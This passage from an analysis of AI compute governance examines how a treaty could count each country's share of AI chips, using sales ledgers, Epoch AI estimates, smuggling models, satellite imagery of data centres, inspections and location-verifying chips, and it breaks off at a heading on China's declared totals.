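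The weakness of shipment records is that chips often change hands after the first sale. Nvidia supplies companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build the chips into servers and sell them on. US prosecutors have accused several Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on towards China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Supermicro's records could have listed every server correctly and still placed them in the wrong country. Prosecutors say the front company had nowhere near the capacity to store or use so many servers. Someone who compared the records with the company's premises might have noticed this.

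Sellers sometimes check installations in person. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed. Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged smuggling. Such a visit can confirm where chips are that day, but not whether they stay there.

Further up the supply chain, the manufacturer knows how much silicon it made for each designer. A US rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), requires foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to vet new customers and report on riskier ones. A foundry's production figures would set an upper limit on each designer's sales, so if Nvidia's ledger listed more chips than TSMC reported making for it, one of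 the two records would be wrong.

A chip registry would join these records. It would list each chip's serial number, model, owner and location, and every sale or move would need a new entry. The register in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is a partial version, limited to members' larger clusters. With a registry, an auditor need not count every chip. If a fraction m of the listed chips is missing, and the auditor picks n serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

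1 − (1 − m)^n

If 10 per cent of items are missing, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of revealing at least one. Estimating how many are missing takes a larger sample.

The closest thing to a registry in US law would be the Chip Security Act, which is still a bill. It would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for verifying whether anyone had diverted them. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a periodic inspection or a signal from the chip, among other options. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the bill's inclusion in the annual defence bill in mid-November, with a final text expected in December. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance,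 which would let a company prepare for them.

Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that they could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if the bill passes, it will not produce a national count for every country, because it applies only to exported chips and leaves out those in the United States. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

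### Megaspeed

The best public test of a seller's records is the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose ownership C4ADS investigated. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites, which is about 50,000, or 37 per cent, fewer than the reported imports.

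Epoch AI assumes that most of the 50,000 chips were newer B200s and converts them to about 111,000 H100e, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and the two counts may have covered slightly different periods. Serial numbers would at least let an investigator identify which 50,000 chips were unaccounted for.

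The case also shows how much compute estimates depend on knowing the chip models. The value of Megaspeed's imports alone suggested about 150,000 H100e. If all 136,000 chips had the mix of models that Epoch AI assumes for the missing ones, they would total about 300,000 H100e.

Megaspeed's purchases probably left little trace in licence files, because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not yet require a licence. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company on 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts that reports had already emerged that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau. House Democrats are seeking the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

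### Relying on records that others control

If those reports are right, they support the main objection to using these records for a treaty. The licence files belong to one government, and the most important shipment records belong to a few companies, mostly American, that profit from sales to the buyers in question. The government or the companies could withhold data or release only the figures that suit them. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept a total from the US Commerce Department that nobody else could audit.

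Treaty drafters may be able to keep the United States from withholding records by making access to its licence files and its companies' ledgers a condition of membership. A 60 per cent threshold cannot be met without the United States, so it would probably be a member whenever the count was close to that threshold. Drafters could not rely on this condition if the threshold were below about 28 per cent, because other states could reach it without the United States.

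Distortion is harder to rule out, but it would have to match other records. To overstate its American sales by a million chips, Nvidia would need matching production at TSMC, shipments in Taiwan's customs data and purchases in its customers' accounts. Nanos and his co-authors make such comparisons commercially, and say they consistently find more GPUs leaving the supply chain than data centres outside China have installed.

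Ledgers are also more reliable for the world total than for each country's part of it. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to China is recorded in the wrong country, but it still counts once in R + N. If neither country has ratified, the mistake does not affect the ratifiers' share. If Malaysia has ratified and China has not, counting all of Megaspeed's missing chips (111,000 H100e) in China instead of Malaysia would lower the ratifiers' share by about half a percentage point, given the world stock at the end of 2025, which would matter only in a very close count. American ledgers and licence files do not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells within China, so a certifier would need Huawei's own records or an outside estimate for those.

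## Estimates by independent analysts

Nvidia keeps its sales records private, but as a listed company it must report its revenue every quarter. Analysts can use that revenue to estimate how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI makes such estimates for the main chip designers and publishes them, so a treaty's certifier could use them without asking any government or company for access.

### Working back from Nvidia's revenue

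Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports for data-centre computing hardware. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price.

In Nvidia's fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that a few per cent came from software and cloud services, which leaves about $99 billion for chips. Roughly 13 per cent of that came from the H20, the slow chip for China, and $11 billion came from the B200, the first chip of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to sell in quantity. That leaves about $75 billion for H100s and H200s. The chip counts in the table are these sums divided by the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges.

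| Model | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75bn | $28,200 | 2.66 million | 1.0 | 2.66 million |
| H20 | $13bn | $12,200 | 1.07 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 | $11bn | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.5 | 0.74 million |
| All | $99bn | | 4.03 million | | 3.56 million |

This calculation is simplified, but the full model's quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* also add up to about 2.7 million H100s and H200s for 2024.

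Price is the least certain input. Epoch AI's range for an H100 or H200 in 2024 runs from $25,000 to $32,000, which would put the first row between 2.3 and 3.0 million chips. The split between models matters less here, since moving $5 billion from the first row to the B200s would raise total compute by 4 to 5 per cent. To combine such uncertainties, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range, then reports the median and a 90 per cent interval. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of these intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median.

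In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that allow a rare check on independent estimates. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is 15 per cent below Huang's, but its figure for H100s and H200s is higher than his, so its total in H100e is only about 7 per cent lower.

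That agreement is weaker evidence for the model's accuracy than it seems, because Huang's figures also influenced the model. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. The corrected model's estimate of H100s and H200s exceeded the number Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to its earlier value.

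### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google's TPUs had no market price during the years in question, because Google used them itself and rented them out. Google buys them from Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was about $20 billion in 2025. Roughly 65 per cent of this came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes some $12 billion to Google. It then estimates a TPU's price by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the estimated cost of making one. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60 per cent margin but $2,000 at 50 per cent, so assuming 50 per cent when the true margin is 60 raises the estimated number of chips by a quarter.

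Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate the mix of TPU models. When it revised the mix and the margins in January 2026, its estimate of Google's compute rose by 36 per cent, although its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5 per cent.

The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip was further off. In January 2026 Epoch AI put total shipments at 2.5 million, after estimating the number of chips at two large sites and guessing what share of Amazon's total they made up. In a note in the data set, it said it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure, although it isn't clear whether "landed" means delivered or running.

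Huawei doesn't publish sales by chip either, and for its chips Epoch AI mostly chooses among other analysts' figures. For the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units, the investment researchers at Bernstein projected 350,000, and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascend chips combined, though it may have meant only those made entirely in China. Epoch AI settled on about 600,000 for the 910C because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail.

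Epoch AI's reliance on SemiAnalysis produces an estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because it reflects Epoch AI's confidence in SemiAnalysis more than the disagreement among estimates. Bernstein's figures, converted at the same rates, come to about 390,000 H100e, and the Commerce Department's to 150,000 at most.

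Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count because the company is listed in Shanghai and states in its annual report how many chips it sold. After subtracting small chips for other uses, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, or about 29,000 H100e.

### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, including more than 10 million that year. Its January 2026 estimate of over 15 million used incomplete data for the last quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million of the 20 million were in operation, assuming that installation takes one quarter. A treaty that counted installed chips would therefore start from a total a fifth lower than one that counted sales.

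Some growth rates describe the stock of chips, and others describe the flow of new ones. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. In November 2026, it estimated that the total stock had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The two rates are close because sales have grown fairly steadily for a while. If sales levelled off, the stock would keep growing.

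Even Epoch AI has blurred the distinction between total capacity and sales. *AI chip production* describes total capacity as having grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Epoch AI calculated that figure from a trend line through quarterly sales. The figure is also out of date because it includes the surge of 2023.

Estimates go out of date quickly, which matters to a certifier. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, the 20 million H100e of December 2025 would be less than two-fifths of the stock in December 2026. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

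### Who owns the chips

To divide the total among owners, Epoch AI again begins with Nvidia, which regularly reports the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from the biggest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI splits that half using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11 to 13 per cent for 2025, because a constant share would have meant Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. For xAI, a developer now owned by SpaceX, it uses the capacity of xAI's data centres instead.

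The five US "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

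These are shares by owner, and Epoch AI says that locating the chips was outside the project's scope. Adding xAI and CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller American cloud companies, brings the American share to about 78 per cent, and the owners that Epoch AI does not list separately include more American ones. The customs-based estimate puts 72 per cent of compute in the United States. The two figures cover different periods, but one would expect the ownership share to be higher if American companies keep more chips abroad than foreigners keep in the United States. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the United States could bring the treaty into force alone under an ownership rule but probably not under a location rule.

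China's share is just over 5 per cent by ownership and about 10 per cent by location. Foreign companies probably don't own enough chips in China to explain the difference, but smuggled chips might. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, adding those chips brings the Chinese share by ownership to about 9 per cent. That would suggest that the customs-based figure for location already includes many of them, though Epoch AI may also have counted Chinese production differently in the two data sets.

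The choice of unit also matters more for China than for anyone else. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 220,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the H20 has high memory bandwidth and is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. If each H20 counted as one H100 and nothing else changed, China's share would rise from about 6 to 11 per cent. Rating all chips this way would also raise the count for newer American-owned chips, so the true effect would be smaller.

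An ownership rule would also need a stricter definition than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI attributes ownership "informally" and assigns xAI's Colossus 2 data centre entirely to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. There is even less data to support a rule based on use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for only five leading developers.

### Two ways to estimate smuggling

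Nobody reports revenue from smuggled chips, so Epoch AI built two models to estimate the quantity of smuggled chips. The diversion model covers chips as they leave legitimate channels, and the resale model covers the market for them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion model starts with allegations in indictments and the press, which total about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the reduced total by the detection rate, the fraction of all smuggling that has been discovered.

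estimate = (alleged compute × fraction that is real and reached China) / detection rate

Using the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two large cases and assuming that reporting is 80 per cent accurate leaves about 150,000 H100e. The rest depends on the detection rate.

| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled compute (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

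Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, which is close to the range in the table. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore comes from one guessed number, for which Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent. It bases this partly on analogy with tax evasion, where about 25 per cent comes to light, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent does. Its main text gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60.

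Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. Annual sales per seller range from about 200 to 12,000 chips, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the United States had blocked the H20. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The result is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

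Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion model. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, and the interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is higher than that of either model alone, which would be reasonable if the models relied on independent evidence. But several cases appear in both, and Epoch AI notes that averaging in itself narrows the interval, so I would be wary of treating 290,000 as a floor.

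Given this interval, China's share of world compute at the end of 2025 could be anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent. The world total hardly changes, because Nvidia's revenue already includes sales of these chips.

### Estimates that share their inputs

Two other groups have published estimates of the total number of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the total for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results in H100e, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

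| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100 equivalents (H100e) but only 23 per cent higher in number of chips. About half of the difference in H100e therefore comes from Epoch AI's assumption that smugglers carried newer chip models.

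Two of the three estimates draw on the third, from CNAS, so their agreement does little to confirm them. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its sales per seller from CNAS. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the size of the Chinese market, all three totals are wrong in the same direction. Only Epoch AI's diversion model provides separate evidence.

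The estimates of legal sales overlap even more. ChinaTalk counts 121,077 A800s and 116,423 H800s, two models that Nvidia designed for China before the H20. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for these chips add up to exactly the same numbers. This is one estimate rather than two, though an official might mistake the agreement for strong evidence.

SemiAnalysis has no total for smuggling in this comparison, but much of Epoch AI's other work uses its figures on Nvidia's prices, the timing of Amazon's deliveries and, above all, Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis puts that output at 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, and Epoch AI's figure of about 800,000 is based on SemiAnalysis's work. Press figures may come from the same sources. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* reports that Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, citing New York Times reporting that drew on Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis,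 among others.

### A list of known supercomputers

Analysts can also list individual machines instead of working from revenue. In 2025 Epoch AI published a data set of more than 500 AI supercomputers dating from 2019 onwards, which it later renamed GPU Clusters (*Epoch impact report 2025*). The compilers looked for public evidence of each system's chips, owner and location. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the data set and China about 15 per cent.

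This list counts each machine in the country where it is located, unlike the ownership data. But it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so every country's total is a lower bound. The Chinese total is probably the least complete, because companies there have good reason not to disclose clusters that contain restricted chips.

However, a lower bound on China's compute is not a lower bound on its share. Suppose the list covers 10 per cent of Chinese capacity, 20 per cent of American capacity and 15 per cent of everyone else's. China's true share is then 25 per cent. If the Chinese and American coverage rates are swapped, it is 8 per cent. The list is useful for proving that particular machines exist, and a state that declared less compute than the list shows would need to explain the discrepancy, but the list is a poor basis for S, the ratifiers' share. Satellite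 images can improve coverage, mainly of the largest sites.

### Could a certifier rely on outside estimates?

The best argument for these estimates is that they cover states outside the treaty without those states' consent. The analysts also have no territory or chip stock, so they have no national share to defend. OPEC members turned to outside analysts when they did not trust one another's oil production figures. Epoch AI publishes its code and keeps a public log of its corrections, so a state that disliked a result could find the assumption behind it and rerun the model with a different one. It could not do that with a figure from an intelligence agency.

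The guessed inputs are a serious weakness, but they affect some shares much more than others. Cutting the Trainium2 estimate from 2.5 to 1.4 million chips removed about 740,000 H100e. Nearly all of it was American-owned, so both the American and world totals fell, and the American share dropped by less than one percentage point. An error about Huawei or smuggling affects almost only China's share. China would have had about 4 per cent of world compute at the end of 2025 using the Commerce Department's figure for Huawei and assuming no smuggling, but 14 per cent using Epoch AI's figure for Huawei and the top of its smuggling range. Outside estimates, like customs data, are therefore accurate enough for a count that depends on the American share, but not for one that depends on a few percentage points of Chinese compute.

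Analysts who are independent of governments are also not necessarily neutral. CNAS, ChinaTalk and SemiAnalysis are American, and SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry. Epoch AI sells custom research and advisory services, and it advertises on its homepage that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust it. DeepMind's parent company owns more AI compute than anyone else. None of this shows that the figures are biased, but a Chinese official asked to accept a treaty obligation based on them would still want Chinese analysts to check the work. Epoch AI's main sources do not include public Chinese estimates of comparable detail.

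Finally, no one has to give these analysts data. Epoch AI could separate Google's TPU spending from that of Meta, another Broadcom customer, partly because Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Meta disclosed this because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia did not disclose the largest cloud companies' share of its revenue, and when it resumed the next quarter, it described a different group of customers. Such gaps already hinder research, and they would be a bigger problem if companies knew that their remarks to investors could help bring a treaty into force. Members could require their own chip designers to publish sales by model and country, which would replace most of the guesses about Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but the requirement would not cover Huawei unless China joined.

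## Satellite images, power data and site visits

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building with tens of thousands of them needs cooling equipment large enough to photograph from space. An analyst can estimate the building's compute from that equipment without knowing who bought the chips or what they cost. The method also works in countries that have not joined the treaty.

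Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images taken months apart show when builders cleared the land, closed the roof and installed the cooling. In the United States, operators normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application gives the generators' number and capacity and sometimes includes blueprints. Many other countries publish no such documents.

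### From cooling units to H100e

The estimate takes three steps:

IT power = heat each cooling unit can remove × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / power per chip

compute = number of chips × H100e per chip

IT power is the electricity available to the servers and the network between them. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by its server and the network.

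Suppose an image shows eight cooling towers that can each remove 27.5 megawatts (MW) of heat, or 220 MW in all. Dividing by an assumed overhead of 1.1 gives 200 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's figures for two real sites imply about 2.2 kilowatts for each Nvidia B200 and 1.6 kilowatts for each Huawei Ascend 910C.

| Chip assumed | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Compute (H100e) | Range if the power is wrong by a factor of 1.4 |
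|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 91,000 | 2.5 | 227,000 | 162,000–318,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 125,000 | 0.76 | 95,000 | 68,000–133,000 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's own assessment that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The two ranges don't overlap, so a wrong guess about the chip causes a larger error here than a typical mistake about the cooling.

The cooling model has done well in the few tests available. For a Google building in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers, and a permit document implies about 212 MW. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. However, Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Misidentifying the equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers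 at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Satellite images cannot show the chip model. If no document names it, Epoch AI infers it from the chips that the owner was acquiring about a quarter earlier. In those cases, the satellite method relies on sales estimates for the assumption that would do the most damage if wrong, so it cannot independently check those estimates on this point.

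### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the method to one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images of its three zones, which contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

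Three of the four buildings seemed to be running by August 2026. Their fans showed up as coloured smears in the images, which indicates that they were turning, and there was vapour over at least one cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* predicts that the fourth building will start up in late December, three months after a local government notice about its completion.

Because the images did not show how full the three running buildings were, Epoch AI multiplied their capacity by 76 per cent, the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding development zone, and got 170 MW. It then assumed that Huawei had equipped each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This produced an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

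The result is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the three buildings were full, the central estimate would rise to about 107,000. If they held B200s, it would be about 193,000, well above the interval. B200s are unlikely at Huawei's own site, but a Chinese cloud company's site could hold either Huawei or Nvidia chips.

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.112 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has 7 per cent of its compute, or between 3 and 13 per cent if only the uncertainty about Horinger is counted. The figure for Colossus 2 is more certain because the company disclosed chip numbers and power in a filing for investors. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power, so an official who compared only megawatts would overstate its relative compute by a factor of about 2.5.

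Even the full interval at Horinger is small for a treaty's purposes. If world compute kept growing at its recent pace, it passed 50 million H100e in late 2026, so the interval spans about 0.2 per cent of the total. Errors specific to one site also tend to cancel out over hundreds of sites. But an occupancy rate or chip mix that is wrong for all of China would shift the whole national figure.

### Small sites, empty halls and stored chips

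Epoch AI estimates that its database of AI data centres covered 46 per cent of the world's operating AI compute on 3 December 2026, with an interval of 30 to 79 per cent. This is much better coverage than its older list of supercomputers provided. However, most of the sites are American, so national shares taken directly from the database would be misleading.

SemiAnalysis sells a broader database, which tracks more than 1,000 facilities in China with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Earlier published estimates of Chinese capacity had differed by a factor of 15. The firm's figures cover data centres of every kind and put the United States at about 50 per cent of world capacity at the end of 2026 and China at about 22 per cent. The customs-based estimate of AI compute puts them at 72 and 10 per cent. Total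 data-centre power is therefore a poor substitute for AI compute, since using it would more than double China's estimated share.

Sites below 100 MW are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features. Some large ones are inconspicuous too. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A 50 MW hall full of B200s would hold about 57,000 H100e, so a state would need about nine such halls to hide 1 per cent of world compute.

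Military facilities are hard to find and hard to assess from images. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and an army has little reason to publicize its sites. An image of a base might show cooling units without revealing whether they serve AI chips, radar equipment or an ordinary office network. Shared buildings are also hard to assess, because the cooling serves all the tenants, whose chips may count for different states under a rule based on ownership or use.

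Chips in storage give off no heat. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have more than seven times the compute at Horinger, and they could be stored in an ordinary warehouse. If the treaty counted them, a certifier would need customs or sales records to find them.

Images are more useful against exaggeration. A state outside the treaty might try to delay the treaty's entry into force by claiming an extra 500,000 H100e. If the chips were B200s, they would need roughly 440 MW of IT power and matching cooling. The Federation of American Scientists found a smaller apparent overstatement at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the data centre's steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. In August the steelwork was still only nearing completion, though the developer may have meant something else by "steel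 structures".

Electricity records can narrow the estimate if they include power generated on site. In May 2025 the public utility in Memphis said that xAI's first Colossus site was receiving 150 MW and that xAI had requested another 150 MW. Aerial photographs from that spring also showed 35 gas turbines at the site, though xAI had permission for only 15. The utility's figure alone would therefore have understated the site's supply. Thermal images may help in future, because a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres across.

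Satellite images would cost a treaty body little. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, too much for many researchers. At $1,000 each, quarterly images of 500 sites would cost $2 million a year, while the Colossus 2 data center alone cost about $36 billion.

### What inspectors could add

Inspectors inside the building could determine the chip model and the occupancy rate, the two largest assumptions about Horinger. Nvidia packs 72 B200s into a rack, so 110,000 would fill about 1,530 racks, which a small team could count in a day or two. Opening a few at random would confirm the chip model and show whether any were empty.

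Serial numbers would guard against an operator moving the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors. Suppose a site declares 113,000 chips and the inspectors look for 400 serial numbers drawn at random from its list. If they cannot find 20 of them, about 5 per cent of the declared chips (give or take 2 percentage points) are missing, which is between 3,300 and 8,000 chips. To find chips that the operator left off the list, the inspectors would have to choose racks at random and check the serial numbers in them against the list.

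A power meter can also help check the chip count if the operator runs every chip at full load. At the rate above, 110,000 B200s should draw about 240 MW. An ordinary month's electricity bill is weaker evidence, because idle chips use less power. Site visits can turn up large discrepancies. When Nvidia did its own count at Megaspeed, it found far fewer chips than the reported imports.

Inspections would mainly improve the estimate of R, the ratifiers' compute, because states that have not ratified need not admit inspectors. Even ratifiers have no duty to admit them until the treaty takes effect, unless they agree to early inspections in a separate arrangement or as a condition of depositing their instruments of ratification.

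### Feasibility and cost in the literature on verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how states could check one another's AI activities. They drew on 18 expert interviews and describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own:

- security features built into the chips
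- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

This scheme uses satellite images and surprise inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them, for example by building underground or under water.

The technical layers are the most expensive. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might need one device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. If states relied on security features inside the chips and those proved faulty, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Most of the open technical problems were receiving little or no research in early 2025. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start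 sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that shares a secret with only a few loyal people.

A compute threshold needs much less verification than the six layers provide. Most of their effort goes into finding out what the chips are doing, whereas certifying a share requires only the chips' number, model and location or owner. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which they rate as less technically demanding than the other methods that rely on equipment outside the chip. Small users could be exempt. Baker and colleagues also consider facts about ownership less sensitive than facts about use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The difficulty is that inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of chips already in service.

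*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. For a national chip count, getting access to states that have not ratified the treaty is a bigger obstacle than secrecy.

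### Chips that report their location

Location checks built into chips could help with that access problem. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster.

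This is precise enough to detect some kinds of smuggling. A signal from a server in Singapore would take more than 40 milliseconds to travel over fibre to Inner Mongolia and back, so a reply after 5 milliseconds would rule out Inner Mongolia. The method could not easily distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the border, because the extra distance adds only a fraction of a millisecond and network equipment can add more than that.

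The secret key is the weak point, because someone who extracted it could use a small device in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and forthcoming AI chips are robust, and they cite cases in which individual researchers on low budgets defeated the protections of leading companies. A chip that stays offline sends no reply, so the server could not distinguish a chip in storage from one that was broken or in use on a closed network.

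Some of the technology chips need to report their location already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with the kind of security features that can sign messages. But no US law required location reports as of November 2026, when the Chip Security Act was still a bill. If Nvidia made the reports a condition of sale, they would cover its chips even in countries that had not ratified the treaty, but they would not cover Huawei's. Like Nvidia's sales records, the reports would also be under American control.

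## Declarations by states and reports by data-centre operators

China's industry ministry announces the country's total AI compute every quarter. The latest total is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. No other large country appears to publish a comparable total.

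### Converting China's total to H100e

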